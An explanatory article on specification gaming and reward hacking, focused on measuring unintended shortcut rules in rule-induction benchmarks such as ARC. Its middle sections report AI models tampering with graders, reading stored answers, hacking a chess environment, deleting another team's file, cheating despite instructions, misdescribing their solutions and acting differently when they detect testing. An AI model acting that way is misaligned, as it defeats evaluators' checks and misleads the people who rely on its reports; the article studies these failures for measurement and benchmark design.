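# Specification gaming and how to measure unintended shortcuts in rule-induction benchmarks

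## What specification gaming is, and what a rule-induction benchmark asks

Specification gaming is a failure in which a computer system does what its instructions literally require but not what the person who wrote them wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the usual definition: "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its example is a student who copies a classmate's homework. The teacher wants the student to learn the material, but the mark depends on whether the answers are right, so the student can get a good mark by copying without learning anything.

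Every case of specification gaming involves an intention, a specification, and behaviour that fits the specification but not the intention. The intention is what somebody has in mind, which is usually less complete than they suppose. The specification is whatever determines in practice whether an attempt counts as a success. Krakovna and colleagues use the word broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. For a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), it would include the instructions, the worked examples and the scoring program. A system can game a specification without wanting to cheat or being aware that cheating is possible. A boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the course gamed its specification, whether or not it had any internal representation of a race.

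Nobody can therefore identify specification gaming from the behaviour alone, without knowing what the task's author wanted. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, once made a move that astonished human experts and proved pivotal in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues put this unforeseen solution on the same spectrum as the undesirable surprises, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. The need to know the author's intent is a real difficulty in a rule-induction benchmark, because the solver does not get to see the author's rule.

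### Reward hacking, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralisation

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) contains a toy problem that helps to separate specification gaming from several overlapping terms. A solver receives a list of trains, a description of the cars that each one pulls, and a label for each train, eastbound or westbound. It must write a rule that explains the labels. The intended rule is "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A program runs the submitted rule on the listed trains and compares its output with the given labels. This extensional check establishes only that the rule gives the right labels on the listed examples. A solver that submits the names of the eastbound trains instead of a rule is gaming the specification, because its answer gets every label right and passes, though it doesn't mention red cars and can't be applied to any other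 train.

It becomes reward hacking when the thing exploited is the reward signal used in training, or a score that stands in for it. If the developers train the solver on the verdicts of that same check, each passing list makes further lists more likely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal basis. Let J₁(π) be the true value of a policy π (a way of behaving) and J₂(π) its value according to the proxy, the reward actually in use. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

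J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

That is, the proxy ranks π higher and the true reward ranks π′ higher. For the trains, let J₂ count correct labels on ten listed trains and J₁ correct labels on ten new ones, half of them eastbound. The list of names scores 10 on the proxy but only 5 on the new trains, since it treats all of them as westbound. A general but slightly faulty rule might score 9 on both, so the proxy ranks the list higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. However, "hackable" means only that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one, and a given training run may not find that change.

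Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" inconsistently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats them as synonyms, whereas *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses specification gaming for the general failure and reward hacking for exploiting a reward signal or evaluation mechanism. A LessWrong forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, argues that the blanket term hides a distinction between behaviour that a faulty training reward has reinforced and cheating on a task stated in the prompt. A model may learn flattery from a faulty reward without cheating on any stated task, and it may cheat on a stated task even though its training rewarded only correct outcomes. The narrower sense of reward hacking therefore seems worth keeping. For example, a solver that interprets a puzzle differently from how its author intended and happens to pass has satisfied the specification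 in an unintended way, even if no reward was involved.

Shortcut learning concerns which features a learned rule relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Suppose the red car is also the longest car in every listed train. A solver might settle on "a train goes east if it has a long car". Unlike the list of names, this is a general rule, and it will keep working on new trains from the same yard, but it fails when a short red car turns up. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where shape, location and the number of white pixels all predicted the answer. The network learned location. Test pictures with the same regularities could not have revealed this. The network's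 performance fell to guessing only when the researchers moved the objects. In a looser sense, a shortcut is any way of reaching a passing answer without using the intended rule, which includes both the list of names and the long-car rule.

In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct but the system still learns the wrong goal. For example, an agent might work the switch at a railway junction and earn a reward only when it sends a train the right way. Throughout training, a signalman beside the track points in the correct direction, and the agent learns to follow him. If he is replaced by one who points the wrong way, the agent competently misdirects every train, although it can still see the red cars. This example adapts an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow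 an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward. To count as goal misgeneralisation, the agent must retain the capabilities needed for the intended goal while its behaviour fits a different one, so a system that merely breaks doesn't qualify.

The distinction between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization depends on what counts as the specification. Shah and colleagues count the specification as correct because the reward was correct. But in the broad sense of the term, the specification includes the training environment, so an environment in which the signalman is never wrong looks like a defect in the specification too.

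### Rule induction and the ARC format

Rule induction means inferring a general rule from a few examples and applying it to new cases. In an example from Helff and colleagues, an alien plant with purple leaves is toxic and another with green leaves is safe. A reasoner who concludes that purple-leaved plants are toxic can use that rule to make a prediction about a third plant. The solved examples are the demonstrations, and the new case is the test input. The intended rule is the one the task's author had in mind, and any other rule that fits all the demonstrations is an unintended one.

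The best-known benchmark of this kind is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as a test of general intelligence for humans and machines. Each task shows example pairs of input and output grids, usually two to four pairs and 3.3 on average. A grid has between 1 and 30 cells on each side, and each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as colours. The solver receives a test input, occasionally two or three, and must construct the whole output grid, including its height and width. In one task, the unstated rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. In another, it is to extend a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle.

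A grid earns credit only if every cell matches, and the solver never has to state the rule. Chollet allowed three trials for each test input, partly because a task "may be slightly ambiguous". Later evaluations have commonly allowed two, as *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) does. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the format with harder tasks.

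Chollet took some precautions against shortcuts. He kept a private set of tasks so that developers could not write solutions for them in advance. He also avoided generating most tasks with a program, since a solver might then reverse-engineer the generator instead of reasoning about each task. Finally, he listed the prior knowledge that ARC assumes: objects persist and can touch, objects can be counted, and shapes have symmetries and insides.

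However, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that nearly all ARC evaluations give language models each grid as a matrix of integers rather than a coloured picture, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for the colours. The digits are meant to be arbitrary labels, but 7 is larger than 3 while orange is not larger than green, so the encoding adds an ordering that was not in the original task.

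### Why the examples never settle the rule

For example, a small ARC-style task might have a row of three cells as input and a single cell as output. In the demonstrations, 2 5 8 becomes 5, and 1 4 6 becomes 4. The intended rule is "take the cell in the middle", and someone looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of another. A solver that reads digits could instead "take the middle-sized number", which also fits both demonstrations. If the test input is 3 6 9, both rules give 6 and both solvers get full marks. Telling them apart requires an input such as 7 3 9, where the middle cell is 3 but the middle-sized number is 7. Beger and colleagues found models stating rules of this kind, about the order of the digits, on ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark in the same format.

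The author could eliminate the middle-sized number as a possible rule by adding 7 3 9 to the demonstrations, but other rules would still fit. If a rule fits the demonstrations, changing its output on any other input gives a different rule that fits just as well. There are 1,000 possible rows of three digits. Two demonstrations fix the output for two of them, and each of the other 998 can have any of ten outputs, so 10⁹⁹⁸ rules fit. Requiring the correct answer on one test input reduces that to 10⁹⁹⁷. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion. More evidence of the same kind eliminates some candidates but still leaves more than one.

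Almost all of these rules are absurd lookup tables that no sensible solver would propose, but to rule them out a solver must rely on something other than the examples. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, which Beger and colleagues list among ARC's working assumptions. What counts as simple, though, depends on the vocabulary. Nelson Goodman showed this with his invented word "grue", which applies to things observed before some date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, and predicting that the next one will be green seems simpler only to someone who already describes things in terms of green. The row task has the same feature on a small scale. In Python, the intended rule is `row[1]` and the unintended one is `sorted(row)[1]`, which is only slightly more complex.

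Solvers may not share the preference for simpler rules. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports that language models often produce hypotheses that explain all the observations but are not the simplest. Chollet did not expect that picking the simplest program consistent with the demonstrations would be enough to solve ARC.

Shah and colleagues showed this failure in Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. They gave it ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model has to ask the user for the unknown values. Each example contained exactly two unknowns. Gopher coped with expressions that had one or three, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "always ask at least one question".

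Careful design can reduce the number of rules that fit the examples. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) presents a text game in which the player must work out from past episodes which weapon defeats which guardian. Suppose the episodes show only that a ranger who is a prophet falls to a large red weapon, and that a captain who is a chirurgeon falls to a short purple one. Then "ranger" might determine the size, or the colour, or nothing if "prophet" determines both. The game therefore requires the demonstrations to include pairs that vary one attribute while the other stays fixed, and to show every attribute value at least once. This identifiability condition makes a success easier to interpret, but it singles out the intended rule only among the kinds of rule that the designers considered. Lookup tables outside that family can still fit the demonstrations.

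So a correct output cannot show which rule produced it. Output accuracy is the share of test inputs answered correctly, and any two rules that agree on the test inputs receive the same accuracy, however much they differ elsewhere. ARC tasks usually have a single test input, so different rules can easily agree on it. Fit to the demonstrations is still a good guide to the answer. Moghe and Chin had a language model write several candidate programs for each ARC task and ranked them by how well they reproduced the demonstrations. This captured about 95% of what a perfect choice among the candidates would have achieved. But a program that fits the demonstrations and gets the test grid right may still use a rule that the task's author never thought of.

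### Reasoning models and verifiers

The solvers of most interest at present are reasoning models, language models whose training leads them to write out extended reasoning before they answer. A common way to train them is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tülu 3* (2024). *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The model receives a question and generates several candidate answers a₁, …, a_G. A verifier V, a program that checks whether an answer passes, returns a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ) of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely, and the loop repeats with another question.

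Verifiers are appealing partly because they seem hard to fool. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a reasoning model using fixed rules to check final answers. It avoided neural networks as judges on reasoning tasks, reporting that they were susceptible to reward hacking. A fixed rule is harder to exploit, but if it checks only the final answer, it gives the same reward however the model reached that answer. An extensional check on the trains would therefore reward the list of names as highly as the rule about red cars.

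There is some evidence that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after this training, on eight tasks that offered an opportunity to game the specification. The rate of gaming was higher after training in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. One pair also differed by another form of training, and none of the tasks involved rule induction, so the result is only suggestive for benchmarks like ARC.

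### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance and competence. Performance is what a subject observably does, such as its score on a test, while competence is the underlying ability the test is supposed to measure. Beger and colleagues apply this distinction to ARC-style tasks and criticize most AI studies for reporting accuracy and assuming it is a good proxy for competence.

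Performance can overstate or understate competence. A solver that picks the middle-sized number may answer correctly without understanding the intended rule, if the test input happens to give the same answer under both rules. A solver that grasps the intended rule but colours one cell wrongly has much of the competence, yet scores zero under exact-match scoring. Low accuracy is therefore ambiguous too, although discussions of shortcuts tend to focus on cases where accuracy overstates competence.

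What counts as competence here is open to dispute. Chollet took it to be a humanlike general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and he suggested that a machine that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. He called these claims highly speculative and said they might fail if ARC turned out to be vulnerable to "unintelligent shortcuts". He also listed as a weakness that nobody had yet established ARC's validity, meaning whether an ARC score predicts success at anything else.

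## Recorded examples of specification gaming

Chollet had reason to worry about shortcuts, since programs had been finding them for decades. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind gathered about 30 known cases into a public spreadsheet. Most came from existing lists, including those by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and a collection of surprises from evolutionary computing by Joel Lehman and colleagues. Anyone can submit a case through a form, and Krakovna standardises the descriptions and decides which cases belong. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 cases in 2020, and *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list stored in April 2024, has 62. The newest case in that copy dates from 2021, so the copy contains almost nothing about language models.

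The list includes a behaviour only if it is clearly a hack; a solution that is merely poor or surprising to the researchers doesn't qualify. For example, Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Fumbling the block would not have qualified, but the arm flipped it over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

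Other entries are harder to judge. An agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* made a key reappear through an apparent flaw in the emulator, but the entry includes a note that this may be an intentional feature of the game, in which case the behavior would not be specification gaming.

A list like this can show that a failure is possible and what forms it takes. Krakovna has also found it useful in argument, because people who hear about a single case tend to reply that the designer should just close the loophole, and fifty cases make that reply much less convincing.

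However, the list cannot show how often specification gaming happens. The spreadsheet has columns for the description, the authors and the original source, but none for the number of runs. The sample is also uneven, because one 1994 paper by Karl Sims on evolved creatures supplies three of the 62 entries, and people don't submit agents that behaved as intended. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a bigger collection with the same problem. It contains 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents, taken from public posts, and an automatic classifier labelled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking. That percentage is a share of complaints and can't be converted to a share of runs, because the number of runs without complaints is unknown.

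### What the early programs exploited

The cases below involve programs that researchers trained or evolved for one narrow task, mostly between the 1990s and 2019. I group them by what the program exploited because each kind of weakness needs a different fix.

The most familiar weakness is in the reward formula. In an example Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the designers wanted an agent to finish a boat race in the computer game *CoastRunners* as fast as possible. They rewarded it for hitting green blocks beside the track to help it along. The agent went in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly, because its points did not depend on finishing.

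Researchers call intermediate payments of this kind reward shaping. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ = 1, the payments around any closed loop add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm broke this condition in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal without charging it for moving away. Suppose that each lap of a loop brings the bicycle 10 metres closer and then takes it 10 metres back, at one point per metre. The lap earns 10 points under their scheme but 10 − 10 = 0 if retreat costs as much as progress pays. Their agent learned to circle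 the goal.

Evolutionary search also exploits reward formulas. It generates many candidates, keeps those that score best, varies them and repeats. Krčah (2008) used it to try to breed simulated creatures that could jump, and scored each one by the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. This score was meant to reward creatures for lifting their whole body off the ground, but the search produced creatures with a long vertical pole that raised that block by flipping over instead of jumping.

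A sound formula can still fail if the simulator is wrong. Feldt (1998) evolved programs to control the landing of an aircraft. Some of them applied forces too large for the simulator to store, and the resulting overflow caused it to record the forces as zero. These programs received perfect scores for landings that no real aircraft would survive. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulations because they stem from a false assumption that the designer never considered. Similar failures occur in physical hardware. Bird and Layzell (2002) ran an evolutionary search on a real circuit to produce an oscillator, but the circuit became a radio that picked up signals from neighbouring computers.

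Human judgement can replace a reward formula, since people often find it easier to recognise a good result than to define one. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used human judgement to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People judged videos of its behaviour, a second program (the reward model) learned to predict their judgements, and the hand learned to get high scores from the reward model. Instead of grasping the object, the hand learned to hover between it and the camera, which looked like grasping to the evaluators. In other cases, people judged correctly but the reward model generalised badly. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) found that an agent in the Atari game *Hero* earned reward for shots that just missed a spider, because their reward model scored them as hits. More feedback can correct a reward model, but it wouldn't help with the robot hand unless the evaluators also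 had another camera angle.

The closest historical parallels to an automatically scored benchmark involve GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolutionary search. In one of two failures that Weimer described in 2013, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked that the output was sorted. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted because it has no items out of order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Submitting a list of labels instead of a rule exploits a logic task in much the same way.

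In the other failure, the verifier compared the program's output with a file containing the correct output. GenProg deleted that file and made the program output nothing, so the comparison found no difference. More test cases would have fixed the sorting task, but the remedy here was to put the file where GenProg couldn't reach it.

Another example is close to rule induction. Ellefsen and colleagues (2015) evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but presented the two kinds alternately. The networks used the order and learned nothing about the mushrooms. The rule "give the opposite of the last answer" fitted every example, so accuracy would have looked excellent until someone shuffled the examples.

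### METR's tests of frontier models

Early in the list's history, Krakovna knew of no real case in which an agent had taken control of its own reward channel, and suspected that agents had too few available actions to do so. Language models that write and run code have far more actions available. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, gave such models software and AI research tasks and described the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most of the report's examples come from o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

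In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found that answer and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly. In another case, o3 changed the meaning of "equal" so that any comparison with its output succeeded. On a set of programming-contest problems, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported a perfect score. These are attacks on the verifier, like GenProg's, but they required o3 to figure out how the scoring code worked.

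The rate of reward hacking varied widely between sets of tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that o3 could exploit RE-Bench more easily because it could see the whole scoring function, which may also have prompted it to try. The RE-Bench tasks might also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

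These figures are probably too low. METR looked for suspicious runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by asking another language model to review the transcripts, then checked the candidates by hand. When it applied both methods to the same runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found five cases. Inspecting scores identified three of them and the transcript review identified four, with two found by both methods.

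Some cases were also hard to classify. On the programming-contest task, o3 often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them, when there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but admitted that it was unclear whether looking for non-existent answers is cheating. METR uses "reward hacking" for any cheating on a task, although o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. It interprets o3's cheating as a habit learned in training, where cheating earned reward.

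### Whether the models recognise the gap

The boat-race agent had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it could not have known that its designers wanted it to finish the race. It tried actions more or less blindly, and training reinforced whichever ones scored points. METR argues that recent models differ because they understand fairly well what people want and cheat anyway.

The most direct evidence comes from METR asking o3, after it had produced the plan for the graphics-processor task, whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions were what the user intended, so the finding doesn't extend to every hack. Because the question came after the plan, the answers show that o3 could recognise the mismatch when asked about it, but not that it had the mismatch in mind while choosing what to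 do. METR also found related evidence in o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran METR's classifier over the reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries and shared the 15 most suspicious instances, and METR confirmed that these contained explicit reasoning about the hacks.

Some cheating persists despite clear instructions, which suggests that misunderstanding is not its cause. METR added four different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to use the intended method, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a 2026 METR follow-up in which an Anthropic agent used a workaround even though its instructions prohibited workarounds.

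Evidence from other experiments is more mixed. In a test by Palisade Research, models had to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won normally, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, ran a related test on OpenAI's Astra, with a prompt that described the task as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. But Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. After Hoang defined "your own ability" in the prompt as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. With so few runs,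 a true rate as high as 45% would still produce no cases about one time in twenty. Even so, the drop from 20 out of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that much of the apparent cheating with the original prompt came from an ambiguous specification.

The largest of these prompt experiments had a result between METR's and Hoang's. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the rate at which models cheated from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still produced passes by cheating and four cheated more than before. The simplest explanation for the drop is that many models treated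 web searches as allowed until the prompt forbade them.

A model that can recognise a hack may not accurately report its own. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a subtler case with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An automatic grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions of them looked so honest that peralice first suspected a fault in the grader. The numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did.

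### Rates in 2026

Developers now publish some rates of specification gaming in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests on tasks that have no legitimate solution. A later section discusses planted opportunities of this kind, including the benchmarks ImpossibleBench and BaitBench. The rates below are from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card.

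| Tasks | Model | Hacking rate, no added instruction | Hacking rate, told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less than its predecessor in all four comparisons. Opus 4.6 hacked more on the computer-use tasks when the prompt told it not to hack, much like the four models that got worse in Kouremetis's experiment.

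Reported rates are much lower in ordinary use. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic reports problem behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and describes that behaviour as aimed at finishing the user's task. This is consistent with the table, because a model given an impossible task can only hack or fail, whereas most everyday requests can be met honestly. A single task may also involve many completions, and the reported rate includes only the behaviour that monitoring detects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise separates several kinds of test, including one for whether the model declines to exploit a planted loophole during hard problems and another for deception about coding work.

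Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. But the 37.1% is a share of passing runs. Only 41.5% of runs passed, so about 15% of all runs were passes obtained by cheating. That 15% is the fairer figure to compare with 0.3%, and it is still about fifty times larger.

Independent testers have begun to compare how often different developers' agents cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In late 2026 the rates included 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test also counts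 cheating that doesn't involve tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, which satisfied the request only literally, as flipping the Lego block did.

Such rankings depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. On the benchmark peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

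A model can also cheat more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Testing agents in isolation could therefore greatly understate how often the same models cheat in a team.

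Finally, a model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. peralice added one line to a prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, links awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

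Specification gaming is older than language models, and it doesn't require any understanding of what a test is. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case from Wilke and colleagues (2001), in which a researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and replicate slowly there. He then randomised the inputs so that they could no longer recognise it easily, and they evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

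## Checking the tasks for unintended solutions before testing a model

Researchers discovered most of the flaws described above only after a program had exploited them. Designers of rule-induction benchmarks can look for flaws before testing a model, because the demonstrations and test inputs already exist. They write down the intended rule, search for rivals (unintended rules that fit every demonstration), and add a demonstration on which the intended rule and the rivals give different outputs. Some lookup tables will always fit the demonstrations, so the realistic aim is to eliminate the rivals that a solver might plausibly use.

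### Finding rival rules and separating them

Suppose a task's only demonstration is that [3, 1, 2] gives 3, and the intended rule is "take the first element". The largest element is also 3, and so are the length of the list and the sum of the elements after the first. A second demonstration, in which [2, 5, 1, 4] gives 2, eliminates these three alternatives, but "take the first element greater than 1" and "take the larger of the first and third elements" still fit. Adding [1, 4, 2], which gives 1, eliminates both.

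| Rule | [3, 1, 2] | [2, 5, 1, 4] | [1, 4, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| First element (intended) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest element | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Length of the list | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of the elements after the first | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| First element greater than 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Larger of the first and third elements | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of demonstrations matters more than their number. If the author had added [5, 1, 2], [7, 3, 4] and [9, 2, 6] instead, "take the largest element" would still have fit, because each list begins with its largest element. The list that separates the two rules also has to be among the demonstrations. If it appears only as a test input, a solver that chose "largest element" loses marks for a reasonable reading of the evidence, and if it appears nowhere, that solver gets full marks.

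Language models propose rivals like these. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested rules for several list tasks, including one where the intended rule was to keep only the third element. It suggested that rule, but also taking the middle element, the third element from the end, the number before 2 and the number after 0. In a list of five, the third element is also the middle one and the third from the end, so an author who had used only lists of five would need to add one of a different length to tell these rules apart.

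A language model can also help a task's author find rival rules. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline for solving list tasks that would also suit an audit. They prompted a model 64 times for a rule in plain English, had it condense the 64 hypotheses into eight, and had it write eight Python programs for each of those. They ran every program on the examples, and the model could revise a failing program up to three times. To audit a task, its author would keep all the programs that reproduce the demonstrations and run them on new inputs. Any input on which two programs disagree is a candidate for an extra demonstration. The audit would probably work better without the condensing step, which lost about a quarter of the correct hypotheses and would presumably lose rival rules too.

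The results of Parab and colleagues are another reason to do the audit. In 1,092 trials, about a fifth of the total, the pipeline got the test output right even though a language model acting as judge had found no correct rule among the 64 hypotheses or the eight summaries. Some of the final programs may still have implemented the intended rule, since the model could see the examples when it wrote and revised the programs, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

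### How many rivals fit by coincidence

Even features that have nothing to do with the intended rule will sometimes match the labels. Suppose that each train in the eastbound-or-westbound task has m irrelevant features, such as whether its second car has a round roof. If a feature is as likely to be present as absent, it matches the label of one train with probability 1/2, and the labels of all n trains with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its negation (the roof is not round) has the same chance, so the expected number of coincidental rules is

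2m / 2ⁿ.

With m = 40, about 10 rules fit three trains by chance (80/8), but only 0.08 fit ten trains (80/1,024). Each additional train halves the number, so one more train offsets a doubling of the number of features.

This arithmetic assumes that the features are random, independent from one train to the next, evenly balanced between yes and no, and unrelated to the train's direction. Real tasks can violate these assumptions. For example, if nine of the ten trains go east and a feature is present in 90% of trains, the feature fits all ten labels with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9%, which is about 40 times the figure for a balanced feature. If the red car is always the longest, as in the earlier example, length is related to the train's direction. The formula also doesn't apply directly to ARC, where a coincidental rule has to reproduce whole grids instead of single labels.

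*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a more general result. Suppose there are |H| candidate rules, and every bad one gives the wrong label on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The probability that any bad rule fits n random examples is then at most

|H| · (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The 40 features and their negations make |H| = 80, and setting ε = 1/2 gives the earlier formula. Close rivals are much harder to eliminate. If the rivals differ from the intended rule on only a tenth of inputs, the bound for ten examples is 80 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 28, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.08 takes 66 examples.

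Allowing more kinds of rules also makes coincidences more common. A solver might, for example, consider rules of the form "a train goes east if it has exactly one of these two features". Forty features make 780 pairs, or 1,560 rules with their negations, and on average about 1.5 of these will fit ten trains by chance.

Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, trace several common faults of learning programs, including overfitting, to this kind of search, in which a program scores many candidates and keeps the best. One remedy they discuss is randomization testing. For the trains, the task author would shuffle the labels many times and count how many features fit each time. These counts estimate how many features would fit by chance, without assuming the features are balanced.

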